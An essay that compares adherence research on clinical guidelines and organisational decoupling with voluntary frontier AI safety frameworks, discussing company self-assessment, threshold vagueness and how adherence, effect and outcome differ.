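# Do voluntary AI safety frameworks change behaviour? Evidence from medical guidelines and international soft law

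## What voluntary rules ask, and what counts as following them

A voluntary rule is a written standard of conduct that people or organisations can ignore without legal penalty. Doctors work with thousands of them, known as clinical guidelines. Governments agree on them when they cannot get a treaty or do not want one. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also been writing their own, which set out how they will test those models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find any. Whether such rules change behaviour is an old question in medicine and political science and a fairly new one in AI. The answer depends a good deal on what a rule requires and what an observer counts as following it.

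### Clinical practice guidelines

A clinical practice guideline is a published set of recommendations on how to treat a condition. Its authors usually have no power to make clinicians follow it. *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), an Institute of Medicine report that the US Congress requested, adds that the authors must have reviewed the evidence systematically and weighed the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Medical specialty societies, patient advocacy groups, government agencies, health insurers and commercial companies all write guidelines. When the report came out, one international database listed more than 3,700 of them, from 39 countries.

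The quality of medical guidelines varies, and the Institute of Medicine proposed standards to raise it. Panels should include patients as well as experts, members with a conflict of interest should be in the minority, and funders should have no role in developing the guidelines. Panels should also word strong recommendations so that others can check whether clinicians complied. Researchers can't measure adherence to a recommendation to "consider closer monitoring where appropriate", because nothing a clinician does would break it.

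Many panels use a system called GRADE, which rates the evidence separately from how firmly the panel recommends the treatment. The *Brazilian Public Health System protocol for the diagnosis, treatment, and clinical monitoring* of acute ischaemic stroke sets out the four levels of evidence, from "high" (the true effect is probably close to the estimate, and further research is unlikely to change that) down to "very low" (any estimate is uncertain). In the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* of chronic lung transplant dysfunction, "we recommend" means that all or almost all informed patients would follow the advice, while "we suggest" means that most would but a substantial number would not, so the clinician should take time to find out what the patient wants. NICE, which issues guidelines for the health service in England, marks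 a similar difference with the verbs "offer" and "consider".

Strong recommendations usually rest on good evidence. *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, a Brazilian anaesthesia guideline, notes that they can also be reasonable on weak evidence when, for example, the treatment is cheap and carries little risk.

Medical guidelines are not binding, because patients differ. Under NICE's standard wording, reproduced in the ME Association's *NICE Guideline > Professional Responsibility*, professionals are expected to take a guideline fully into account but remain responsible for the decision about each patient. In 2017 *The Times* ran a headline saying that doctors "must" send obese patients to cookery classes. NICE's guidelines director replied that its recommendations never instruct a doctor to do anything (Baker, 2017, *Guidelines, not tramlines*).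 A clinician who departs from a conditional recommendation after talking to the patient is doing what the guideline panel wanted, so the right level of adherence is often below 100%, though no one knows exactly how far below.

### Soft law

Soft law consists of written commitments, not legally binding, between states or other bodies. A signatory that breaks one risks embarrassment and perhaps retaliation, but can't be taken to court for it.

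The Frontier AI Safety Commitments ask companies to publish protocols for handling severe risks from their models. Sixteen companies agreed to them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a protocol. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. It put IBM and Samsung in between: IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

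Seven companies had already made promises to the White House in July 2023, but Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies hadn't explained how test results would affect the decision to release a model. Safety frameworks are meant to provide that explanation.

### AI safety frameworks

A voluntary safety framework is a document in which an AI company says how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do at given levels of danger. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

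A typical framework starts with a short list of risk categories. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each category, the company sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and others stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability.

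OpenAI's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, contains an if-then rule. If a model can give someone with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At a higher threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development.

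Words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave a lot of interpretation to whoever applies the rule, and frameworks also differ in how much they contain. METR found that all twelve frameworks described safeguards for deployment, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven stated an intention to test in a way that would bring out a model's full abilities.

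Each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group approves the account of how each kind of harm might occur. At Anthropic, a "Responsible Scaling Officer" oversees compliance, and the board must approve some of the risk reports. This self-assessment is the largest difference from medicine. The Institute of Medicine said that people with a conflict of interest should make up no more than a minority of a guideline panel, whereas an AI company writes its own rule, runs the tests, reads the results and bears the cost of acting on them. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic, under its 2026 rules, as "grading its own homework", at least until independent reviewers take on more of the work.

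The company also revises the rule. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2026. Some revision is healthy, and the Institute of Medicine also wanted guidelines to change with the evidence. But a company that can revise its rule can also do so to avoid being in breach. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them define the thresholds.

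### Adherence, effect and outcome

People who ask whether a rule "works" may be asking about adherence, effect or outcome. Adherence is the share of occasions on which people or organisations follow the rule. The effect is how much the rule changed their behaviour, compared with what would have happened without it. The outcome is the result the rule is meant to produce, such as fewer deaths or fewer dangerous releases.

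Adherence to a guideline can be high even when behaviour has changed little. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 patients with a certain condition come to a group of hospitals each year, and that clinicians already give 850 of them a particular drug. A new guideline recommends the drug, and the following year 900 out of 1,000 patients receive it. Adherence is 90%, but the share of patients receiving the drug has risen by only 5 percentage points, or 50 patients.

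Even those 50 patients might have been treated without the guideline. If hospitals in a neighbouring region without the guideline went from 85% to 88% over the same year because the drug had become cheaper, the best estimate of the guideline's effect is 2 points, or 20 patients. If the drug saves one life for every hundred people who take it, treating 20 more patients a year saves one life every five years, which no hospital would notice in its death statistics. If the panel was wrong about the drug, patients are no better off.

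The same calculations apply to the Seoul commitments, up to a point. Twelve of the twenty signatories published frameworks, so adherence to the promise to publish was 60%. The commitments' effect must be smaller than that, since Anthropic had published its framework eight months before the summit, and nobody can say with confidence how many of the other eleven companies would have published anyway. The disasters that frameworks are meant to prevent are rare, so a few years without one is weak evidence that the frameworks improved outcomes.

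Adherence is also hard to measure when the rule can change. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and the new version of its framework extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed testing. That may well have been sensible, but a five-month gap between tests would have broken the old rule and met the new one. Anyone comparing adherence across the two versions would therefore see an improvement even if practice had not changed.

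### Symbolic compliance

Symbolic compliance means meeting a rule in documents, titles or reports without changing the practice it was meant to change. The idea comes from organisation theory, where this gap between paper and practice is usually called "decoupling".

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, try to explain why organisations have so many formal policies that bear so little relation to the work. They argue that a policy can coordinate work, but can also show funders, regulators and the public that the organisation is legitimate, which brings money and trust whether or not the policy improves anything. When the policy that outsiders expect does not suit the work, enforcing it strictly would get in the way and create a public record of every failure, but an organisation that dropped it would lose its standing. Managers therefore keep the policy and loosen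 its connection to daily work. They leave decisions to professionals, keep goals vague ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), turn inspections into ceremonies and avoid collecting data on results. Nobody has to lie, because staff and outsiders assume good faith and do not look too closely.

Share buybacks are a useful corporate example because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it bought. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed large US companies over six years from the late 1980s, when investors were pressing managers to be more disciplined with shareholders' money. A company's board would approve a written plan to buy back a stated number of shares, and the stock market usually reacted well. The plan set no date, and some companies then bought only a small fraction of the shares or none. This happened more often where the chief executive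 had power over the board, and where executives knew, for example from past experience or ties to other companies, that they could get away with it. An AI company that published a framework and then released its models on the old schedule would be doing much the same, although test results inside a company are much harder for outsiders to see than share purchases.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this gap between policy and practice had drawn attention away from a more common one, between means and ends. In that case, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy does little for the goal. They expect this where the link between an activity and its purpose is hard to observe, and say it leads to more complicated internal structures, endless reform, and resources being diverted from the organisation's main work.

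Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, examined whether nonprofit organisations around San Francisco used their strategic plans and whether planning helped them achieve their missions. They drew a random sample of 200 organisations and analysed interviews with the directors of 80 that had a strategic plan. In 24 cases the plan sat unused, and in 49 planning had become part of the routine. The directors of these 49 could not tell whether planning helped them achieve their mission, which does not show that it failed to help. The counts are also uncertain, because the coders agreed on how an organisation used its plan only 74% of the time. Still, planning may be more likely to become routine when people beyond the director and the board take part. Such people had taken part at 44 of the 49 organisations where planning became routine, and at 16 of the 24 where it did not.

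An AI company could run every test its framework requires, on time, and still defeat the framework's purpose if the tests could not detect a dangerous model. Anthropic reported a milder version of this problem in 2024. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

Stricter oversight does not fully close these gaps. A research review by Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, concluded that closer monitoring pushes organisations to carry out policies they had adopted for show, but that they may still not achieve the policies' goals. Making rules legally binding does not guarantee that organisations carry them out. Dutch regulations required hospitals to run safety management systems, but de Bree and Stoopendaal (2018) note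 that hospitals did not always put sufficient risk control into practice.

### What each kind of study can show

Records of practice, such as prescriptions or published test reports, show adherence. A researcher with only the second year's records from the invented hospitals would find the 90% but not the 85% that came before. Surveys and interviews add the reasons people give for following or ignoring a rule, which are useful but not always candid. The nonprofit director who called planning helpful "because it's what other people want" was unusually frank.

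A randomised trial can measure an effect because clinicians are chosen by chance to get, say, a reminder or a report on their own prescribing, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. A dozen AI companies are too few for such a trial. Before-and-after studies are easier to run and can follow a guideline as it turns into a checklist, a payment or a law, but without a comparison group, a researcher would attribute all 5 points in the hospital example to the guideline. Studies that compare states or companies that signed a commitment with non-signers must account for the selection effect, the error of crediting a commitment with good behaviour that its signers would have shown anyway.

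Research on AI companies has less evidence to draw on. Scorecards built from public documents can show that a promise is missing or vague, but they reveal little about whether staff keep the promises a company has made. Case histories can show what a company did when keeping its word went against its interests, which is the most informative moment to study, though a handful of cases cannot establish how often companies comply. Inspectors with inside access can compare a company's practice with its policy directly. They can confirm that the tests took place, but may still be unable to tell whether those tests would have caught a dangerous model.

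## Records of practice: how often clinicians follow guidelines

The most direct way to measure how often clinicians follow guidelines is to check their patients' medical records. Until about 2000, researchers had mostly done this for single diseases, types of insurance or regions. McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003), in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*, tried to do it for American medicine as a whole, partly because they thought the lack of a national figure let people keep believing that nothing was seriously wrong.

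### Checking charts against guidelines

The researchers telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 metropolitan areas and asked permission to copy two years of their medical records. Staff physicians reviewed national guidelines and the medical literature on 30 conditions and on preventive care, and turned the recommendations into indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about the care of a particular kind of patient, such as whether someone with a broken hip received antibiotics on the day of the operation. Expert panels rated the validity of each indicator from 1 to 9, and the researchers kept the 439 with a median rating of at least 7. Nurses then read the charts, spending about 50 minutes on each. The score was the number of times patients received the recommended care, divided by the number of times they should have received it.

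The 6,712 patients were eligible for recommended care a total of 98,649 times and received it 54.9% of the time. The rates for preventive care, acute care and care for chronic conditions were all within two percentage points of that average.

Researchers in Australia later applied much the same method to other groups of patients. *CareTrack* (Runciman, Hunt and colleagues, 2012) covered adults. *Quality of Health Care for Children in Australia, 2012-2013* (Braithwaite, Hibbert and colleagues, 2018) covered children up to age 15. *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia* (Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, 2024) covered nursing-home residents aged 65 and over.

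| Study | Patients and period | Indicators | Recommended care delivered | Lowest and highest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGlynn and colleagues | 6,712 US adults, late 1990s | 439 | 54.9% | Alcohol dependence 10.5%, cataract 78.7% |
| Runciman and colleagues | 1,154 Australian adults, 2009–2010 | 522 | 57% | Alcohol dependence 13%, coronary artery disease 90% |
| Braithwaite and colleagues | 6,689 Australian children, 2012–2013 | 479 | 59.8% | Tonsillitis 43.5%, autism 88.8% |
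| Hibbert and colleagues | 294 Australian nursing-home residents, 2021 | 236 | 53.2% | Depression 12.2%, bladder and bowel care 81.3% |

The four totals span more than twenty years and lie within seven percentage points of one another. That is not quite enough to show that care hasn't improved, because the studies cover different patients in two countries, and the 2021 study included only 25 homes in South Australia, none of them privately run. Each team also based its indicators on the guidelines current at the time. If guidelines add requirements as medicine advances, clinicians' scores can stay at 55% even while their care improves every year.

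Adherence on some individual items does look very different between studies. In the American study, 24% of patients with diabetes had their long-term blood sugar tested as often as recommended, while Runciman and colleagues put adherence on this kind of monitoring at 75% in Australia a decade later. That could reflect progress or a difference between the two countries. In the Netherlands, *Why don't physicians adhere to guideline recommendations in practice?* (Lugtenberg, Zegers-van Schaick and colleagues, 2009) notes that general practitioners (GPs) departed from national prescribing guidelines in about a third of cases, and that this share had barely changed in several years. There is therefore no sign of a large overall rise in adherence, but none of these studies repeated the same measurements on the same kind of patient.

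### Where adherence is high and low

Adherence varies widely between conditions, so an average of 55% doesn't mean that a typical clinician follows each recommendation about half the time. Alcohol dependence had the lowest rate in both studies of adults, far below heart disease. The American figure is fairly precise, with 280 patients and a 95% confidence interval of 6.8% to 14.6%. The Australian figure is based on only 12 people, and its interval is 1% to 43%. Small samples tend to produce extreme scores, so some of the gap between the best and worst conditions is probably noise.

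Clinicians followed some types of recommendation much more often than others. McGlynn and colleagues found that patients received 73.4% of recommended visits and similar interventions, 68.6% of recommended medication, and 61.7% of recommended laboratory tests and scans. They received 18.3% of recommended counselling and education, such as advising a smoker with chronic lung disease to quit.

Clinicians followed advice against an action more often than advice to take one. In the Australian study of children, they adhered to 87.2% of indicators that advised against an unnecessary test or treatment, and to 56.2% of those that recommended one. The method may exaggerate this gap because it counts any action missing from the chart as not done, so incomplete records lower adherence to the second kind of indicator and raise adherence to the first. Clinicians also did not always avoid discouraged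 treatments. For example, doctors prescribed acid-suppressing drugs at the first visit to an estimated 41% of thriving babies who had reflux and cried a lot, though with only 92 cases the interval is very wide (15% to 72%).

How often clinicians follow a recommendation can also depend on when it applies. Guidelines recommend a written action plan for every child with asthma. Braithwaite and colleagues estimated that 92% of children leaving hospital after an asthma attack had one, compared with only 47% of children whom a doctor had put on preventive medication. This may be partly because discharge from hospital is a single, obvious moment to hand over a document.

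Adherence also varied between providers, from 32% to 86% among the 39 Australian providers for whom Runciman and colleagues had more than 300 eligible encounters each. Some will have seen patients whose conditions were easier to treat according to guidelines, but a gap that wide suggests that local habits and organisation also matter. Hospital admission forms may be one example. The nurses who reviewed the charts noticed that patients seemed more likely to receive preventive treatment where the form included an assessment of blood-clot risk, but they did not test this formally.

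### Missing notes and justified departures

A nurse reading a chart can score only what somebody wrote down. In the American study, 15% of elderly patients had a flu vaccination recorded in any of their charts, but 85% said they had received one. McGlynn and colleagues used interviews to correct for this, but only for 22 of the 439 indicators. For the rest, they relied on earlier research in which trained people posed as patients and reported what the doctor did. Chart scores were about 10 percentage points lower than scores from these reports, so the true American figure could be as high as 65%.

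The true figure is probably lower, because when researchers compared the pretend patients' reports with audio recordings of the visits, about two thirds of the disagreements concerned care that the pretend patients remembered but the recordings did not confirm. Charts also list some care that never happened. One study put the rate of these false entries at 6.4%, with the rate for physical examinations among the highest. Even allowing for these errors, patients did not receive roughly four in ten of the things that guidelines recommended for them.

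The people in these studies may not have been typical either. The American results cover 37% of the eligible adults. In Australia, Runciman and colleagues telephoned 15,292 households and ended up with 1,154 patients, and more than half of the clinicians and practices they contacted refused access to the records. If those who agreed were more conscientious than those who refused, actual adherence is lower than the published figure, as Braithwaite and colleagues point out about their own volunteers.

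The Australian adult study drew two critical commentaries in the journal that published it. Scott and Del Mar (2012), in *A dog walking on its hind legs?*, suspected that many indicators measured record-keeping. For example, a doctor who tells a patient with arthritis to try a hot pack is unlikely to record it. They also objected that every indicator counted equally. Failing to calculate a severity score for pneumonia counted against a clinician as much as mishandling dangerously high blood pressure, which can kill. Clinicians responded appropriately in only 5% of the 40 encounters with blood pressure that high. A practice could therefore raise its total by attending to trivial items. Scott and Del Mar still agreed that Australian care was falling short and needed routine monitoring.

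Ackermann (2012), in *Barriers to “appropriate care” in general practice*, criticised the indicators themselves. By his count, 380 of the 522 rested on consensus or expert opinion, and only 76 had evidence in the top two grades of Australia's national scale. He questioned whether every patient with a flare-up of chronic lung disease needs a chest X-ray and a blood gas test, as the indicators required. The study of children has a similar weakness, because the source guidelines gave no grade of evidence or strength for 356 of its 479 indicators. When a doctor departs from such a recommendation, it's hard to say whether the doctor or the guideline is right.

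Even a well-supported recommendation will not suit everyone. The Australian nurses left out cases with an obvious reason for departing from the guideline, such as a patient with a history of asthma who should not take beta-blockers, but the researchers admitted they could not list every reason in advance. Their average patient had 2.9 of the conditions under study. Guidelines tend to deal with one disease at a time, so following several at once may be impractical or even harmful.

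Nobody knows how much of the shortfall was medically justified, but it can't have been all of it. In the American study, only 61% of heart-attack patients who were suitable for aspirin received it, although randomised trials had shown that it cuts the risk of death from vascular causes by 15%. The researchers had excluded patients for whom aspirin was inappropriate, so clinicians' judgement about individual patients is a poor explanation for the other 39%, though missing notes may explain some of it.

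### Which recommendations clinicians follow

Most of these studies grouped their results by disease or type of care. *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) looked at the recommendations themselves. The study took place in the Netherlands, where the national college of GPs writes guidelines for its members and most GPs know a new one within a year.

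The researchers chose 47 recommendations from ten guidelines, on matters such as acne, sore throat, high blood pressure and the contraceptive pill. For three months, 61 GPs filled in a form after every consultation to which one of these guidelines applied. The forms gave the researchers 12,880 decisions to compare with specific recommendations. Separately, four of the researchers judged whether each recommendation had certain features that earlier writers on guidelines had suggested might matter. At least three of the four agreed in 87% of the assessments, and they settled the rest in a meeting.

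The GPs followed the recommendations in 61% of their decisions. All twelve features the researchers analysed made some difference. The paper gives the following percentages for four of them.

| Feature of the recommendation | Followed when the feature was present | Followed when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial, or at odds with doctors' values | 35% | 68% |
| Vague and non-specific | 36% | 67% |
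| Requires a change in existing routines | 44% | 67% |
| Based on research evidence | 71% | 57% |

Controversy, vagueness and the need to change routines were most strongly linked to lower adherence, mostly independently of one another. Adherence was higher for recommendations backed by good evidence, but the gap of 14 points was less than half the gap for vagueness. GPs were also less likely to follow a recommendation if it required new skills or extra resources, or if patients would dislike it.

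The lower compliance with vague recommendations is a little surprising, because a vague rule should be hard to break. One explanation is that doctors who can't tell what a recommendation means carry on as before. Another is that the researchers had to choose one reading of each recommendation to score it, so a doctor who read it differently would have been counted as ignoring it. Under either explanation, the finding gives some support for precise wording in voluntary rules, including those of AI companies. The later Australian studies avoided the problem by excluding recommendations with words like "may" and "could" from the start, so their totals cover only the recommendations that were firmer and easier to check.

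These numbers have several limitations. The 12,880 decisions make the comparison look more precise than it is, because it compares features of only 47 recommendations, and the researchers kept features that as few as four recommendations had. A few unpopular recommendations on one disease could change a percentage substantially. The four judges agreed only moderately before they conferred. They knew Dutch general practice well, and may have called a recommendation controversial partly because they knew that colleagues ignored it. The GPs had joined out of interest in the project and recorded their own decisions, though a check on four of them against a trained observer found good agreement.

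The three strongest features together explained 17% of the variation in adherence, so most of it came from differences between doctors, patients and practices, and from chance. Grol and colleagues noted that they had not shown cause and effect. Showing that would require a trial in which some doctors received a clear version of a recommendation and others a vague one.

Later reviews broadly agree with the Dutch results but add little precision. *Factors influencing the implementation of clinical guidelines for health care professionals* (Francke, Smit and colleagues, 2008) brought together twelve systematic reviews. Clinicians were more likely to use guidelines that were easy to understand and try out, and that did not require special resources. One of the twelve also reported higher adherence to guidelines with a clear scientific basis. The reviews disagreed on whether having the intended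 users write the guideline helps.

A more recent synthesis of 25 reviews, *Individual, health system, and contextual barriers and facilitators*, lists unclear guidelines, evidence that lacks credibility, too little time and having no one to lead the change among the most frequent barriers.

This agreement is weaker than it looks because every review in Francke and colleagues' collection that dealt with features of guidelines scored 4.5 or less out of 7 for quality, which indicates major flaws. Most of these reviews gave no effect sizes, so they can support the direction of the Dutch findings but provide little evidence of their size. Some of the underlying studies also consist of clinicians' own accounts of what stops them from following guidelines, which may differ from the actual reasons.

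### High adherence to undemanding advice

The Dutch data also show why adherence is a poor measure of a guideline's effect. Grol and colleagues acknowledged that some recommendations "probably expressed what general practitioners were already prepared to do". Their figures allow a rough estimate of how common this was. The 61% adherence rate comes from 7,915 decisions in which GPs followed a recommendation, and in 6,637 of those (84%) the recommendation did not require them to change their routines.

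The same problem affects the American and Australian totals. A chart that records aspirin after a heart attack does not show whether the doctor learned to prescribe it from a guideline or in medical school. A guideline panel could also raise its adherence rate by recommending more of what clinicians already do.

Recommendations that require a change of routine are more informative, because GPs can't follow them by keeping their old habits. But even the 44% adherence to these recommendations doesn't measure the guideline's effect, since some GPs may have abandoned the old routine before the guideline came out, or for unrelated reasons.

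## Surveys and interviews: the reasons clinicians give

Patients' records can show that a doctor did not follow a recommendation, but they rarely show why. Researchers have therefore asked clinicians for their reasons in well over a hundred surveys. The answers give a good idea of what can stop clinicians from following recommendations, but they are a much worse guide to what clinicians do in practice.

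### Seven groups of barriers

In *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*, Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999) reviewed research published up to January 1998. They kept 76 of 5,658 candidate articles. These contained 120 surveys, with 293 questions about possible barriers to following guidelines. They defined a barrier as anything changeable that limits adherence, and sorted the barriers into seven groups. Researchers in several countries have since based their questionnaires on this list.

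A US government task force recommends that clinicians advise smokers to quit. The middle column gives invented examples of how each barrier could keep a clinician from doing so.

| Barrier | How it could stop a doctor from advising a smoker | Where at least 10% of doctors reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | The doctor has never heard of the guideline | 36 of 46 surveys |
| Lack of familiarity | The doctor has heard of it but doesn't know what it recommends | 28 of 31 surveys |
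| Lack of agreement | The doctor thinks the advice will only annoy the patient | 29 of 47 reasons for disagreeing with specific guidelines |
| Lack of belief in one's ability | The doctor has never learned how to counsel anyone | 15 of 19 surveys |
| Low expectations of the result | The doctor thinks the patient will go on smoking anyway | 7 of 8 surveys |
| Habit | The doctor means to raise the subject but carries on as before | 14 of 14 surveys |
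| Outside obstacles | The appointment is too short | 11 of 17 questions about lack of time |

Cabana and colleagues thought low expectations were an important reason doctors did not counsel smokers to quit. Most doctors knew of the recommendation and agreed with it, but many did not believe they would succeed. Counselling may raise the share of smokers who quit from 3% to only 5%. A doctor who counsels 100 smokers will see about 95 of them carry on, and can't tell which of the other five would have quit without the advice. Two extra quitters per hundred is a large benefit across a country, but an individual doctor is unlikely to notice it.

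Most of the surveys that reported low confidence or low expectations concerned preventive counselling and education. These doubts may help explain why patients in the American study of medical records received only 18% of the counselling that guidelines recommended. But the pattern may just mean that researchers tended to ask these questions about counselling.

The same doubt applies to all the counts in the table. Of the 120 surveys, 70 covered only one type of barrier, and none covered more than five. A survey that covers only awareness can't show whether doctors disagree with the guideline. Cabana and colleagues also listed possible barriers that none of the studies had specifically investigated, such as the influence of drug company representatives and the fear of standing out.

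A questionnaire can miss some of the barriers doctors face. *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation of clinical practice guidelines* (Taba, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey in Estonia, to which 497 of the 1,212 doctors contacted (41%) replied. The most common complaints were having no time to search for information (42%) and lacking medical resources (32%). About a fifth of the doctors also wrote comments, and some mentioned malpractice liability and a lack of motivation, neither of which the questionnaire had asked about.

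Answers also depend on how general the question is. Doctors were more willing to criticise guidelines as a whole, for example as too rigid or too much like a cookbook, than to object to a particular guideline. Surveys of attitudes to guidelines in general are therefore weak evidence of whether doctors will accept a new one.

### Different barriers within one guideline

A doctor may accept one recommendation in a guideline and find the next one unworkable. In the Netherlands, Lugtenberg and colleagues discussed 56 recommendations from 12 national guidelines with 30 GPs in six focus groups. Each recommendation had its own combination of barriers to following it. The GPs disagreed with 68% of the recommendations. They mentioned practical obstacles such as out-of-hours arrangements for 52%, gaps in their own knowledge for 46%, and problems with the recommendation itself, such as unclear wording,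 for 43%.

These percentages are shares of recommendations, so they don't show how many GPs held a view or how often it affected a patient. The participants had also volunteered in return for training credits. The discussions are more useful for their detail. The GPs generally knew that a guideline existed but might not remember details such as the dose of a drug. Their disagreements were more often about whether the advice suited their patients, particularly those with several diseases, than about the evidence.

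The researchers then turned the results into a questionnaire, described in *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence* (Lugtenberg, Burgers and colleagues, 2011). They sent it to all 703 GPs in the southwest of the country, and 264 (38%) completed it. It covered 16 recommendations from four guidelines, and each GP answered questions about two of the guidelines. On average across the recommendations, 30% of GPs cited patients' ability or behaviour as a barrier, 23% cited patients' preferences, and only 9% said they were unfamiliar with the recommendation.

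The barriers varied widely between recommendations, which the averages don't show. Patients' preferences were a barrier for 9% of GPs on one recommendation and for 76% on another, which advised waiting before prescribing antibiotics for an infected eye. Patients often wanted the drug at once. Lack of time was the leading barrier (53%) to giving stroke patients practical information about living with their condition. For a recommendation on treating an overactive thyroid, the leading barrier was GPs' doubt that they could follow it (50%).

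Half of the GPs said they followed that recommendation on overactive thyroid, while 95% said they followed one from the same guideline on referring patients with a lump in the thyroid. A training course might help with the overactive thyroid recommendation, but it would be unnecessary for the referral one and would do little about patients who demand antibiotics for their eyes.

GPs reported lower adherence to the recommendations for which they reported more barriers, and the correlation was strong (−0.82). This is limited evidence that the barriers cause the low adherence, because the same GPs supplied both sets of answers in the same questionnaire, and a GP who admits to ignoring a recommendation has some reason to cite a barrier as justification.

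Working conditions feature more prominently in German studies. *Barriers and facilitators of adherence to clinical practice guidelines in Germany* (Shehu, Kugler and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 studies, with samples from 9 to 1,361 people, and extracted 138 barriers. The largest group, 39 barriers, concerned the working environment and resources, including lack of time, poor cooperation between professions and the cost of treatment. Another 24 concerned the guidelines themselves, and only 10 concerned knowledge. These are counts of separate items in the studies, so the high count for working environment and resources may partly reflect the many ways to describe a shortage of time or money. The reviewers judged that every survey had a high risk of non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't.

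In a survey of 657 people about schizophrenia care, some German clinicians named guidelines' non-binding status as a barrier, while others complained that guidelines restricted their choice of treatment. Making the guideline compulsory would have addressed the first complaint but made the second worse.

Doctors also tend to blame departures from guidelines on factors other than themselves. *In guidelines physicians trust?* (Brenner, Oberaigner and Stummer, 2020) asked 46 German doctors why care for type 2 diabetes departs from the national guideline. Patients' inability to manage the disease was named as a frequent cause by 93%, patients' lack of motivation by 78%, and doctors' disagreement with the guideline by 41%. The sample is small, and sales staff from a maker of diabetes products recruited more than half of it. The doctors may be right, since diabetes care depends heavily on what patients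 eat and how much they exercise. But doctors who preferred not to blame themselves would have given much the same answers, and a survey can't separate the two explanations.

### Reported and measured adherence

Researchers can check one part of what clinicians say, which is whether they follow the guideline at all. A well-known check took place in Ontario in the 1980s, when a national consensus statement recommended that Canadian obstetricians perform fewer caesarean sections. Researchers surveyed the province's hospitals and obstetricians before and after the statement and compared their answers with hospital discharge records.

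The surveys suggested that the statement was a success. Around nine in ten obstetricians knew about it, and more than 80% agreed with it. A third of the hospitals and obstetricians said they had changed their practice because of it. Obstetricians reported that the share of women having another caesarean after a previous one had fallen from 72% to 61%.

Discharge records showed that actual caesarean rates were 15% to 49% higher than the rates obstetricians reported, and that the earlier upward trend had barely changed. Obstetricians' attitudes had been in line with the recommendations before they were published, so the recommendations did little to produce the high level of agreement. Obstetricians also answered only 67% of questions about the recommendations' contents correctly.

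*Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines* (Adams, Soumerai and colleagues, 1999) found ten studies, including the Ontario one, that measured the same practices both by asking clinicians and by a more objective method. They allowed 37 comparisons, on matters from cancer screening to drugs for heart attacks. Self-reported adherence was higher than the objective measure in 87% of the comparisons, and the median overstatement was 27 percentage points. Adams and colleagues noted that this was more than the improvement many programmes to promote guidelines achieve. Such a programme could therefore appear to work even if it changed only what clinicians said they did.

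Dutch GPs reported 77% adherence on average in 2011, and subtracting 27 points would leave 50%. The gap varies too much between practices to be used as a standard correction, but it gives some idea of how far off a survey can be.

Incomplete records explain only part of the gap, because clinicians also overstated their adherence when researchers checked it against prescriptions or sent actors posing as patients. Adams and colleagues suspected that clinicians described what they knew they should do. Consistent with this, the doctors were apparently unaware of the guideline in two of the five comparisons that found no overstatement, though two cases are weak evidence.

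Some clinicians are probably mistaken about their own work. *Clinician Awareness of Adherence to Hypertension Guidelines* reports on a survey sent to 139 clinicians at three American medical centres for veterans. The 86 who replied believed that 75% of their patients were on the recommended drugs, but the true figure was 67%. They also believed that 68% had their blood pressure under control, when only 43% did. Individual clinicians' beliefs about their performance did not correlate significantly with their actual performance.

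The clinicians with the worst results overestimated themselves the most, but arithmetic alone would produce this pattern. If everyone guesses about 75% regardless of their results, those with the lowest results will overestimate the most, so the pattern doesn't show that bad doctors are especially deluded. The lack of correlation between clinicians' guesses and their results is more important, because it means that researchers couldn't have used the survey even to rank clinicians.

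### Adherence under observation

Watching clinicians avoids the problems of asking them, but people who know they are being watched may change what they do, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. This is a serious problem in measuring hand hygiene, because hospitals usually do so by sending an auditor to the ward.

Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, examined two hospital units where an electronic system recorded every use of soap and alcohol rub for eight months. According to EHS Today's *Hand hygiene greatly improves when auditors are present*, during 12 audits staff in the hallways cleaned their hands at a rate of 3.75 times an hour where they could see the auditor and 1.48 times where they could not. The rate had been 1.07 in the preceding weeks.

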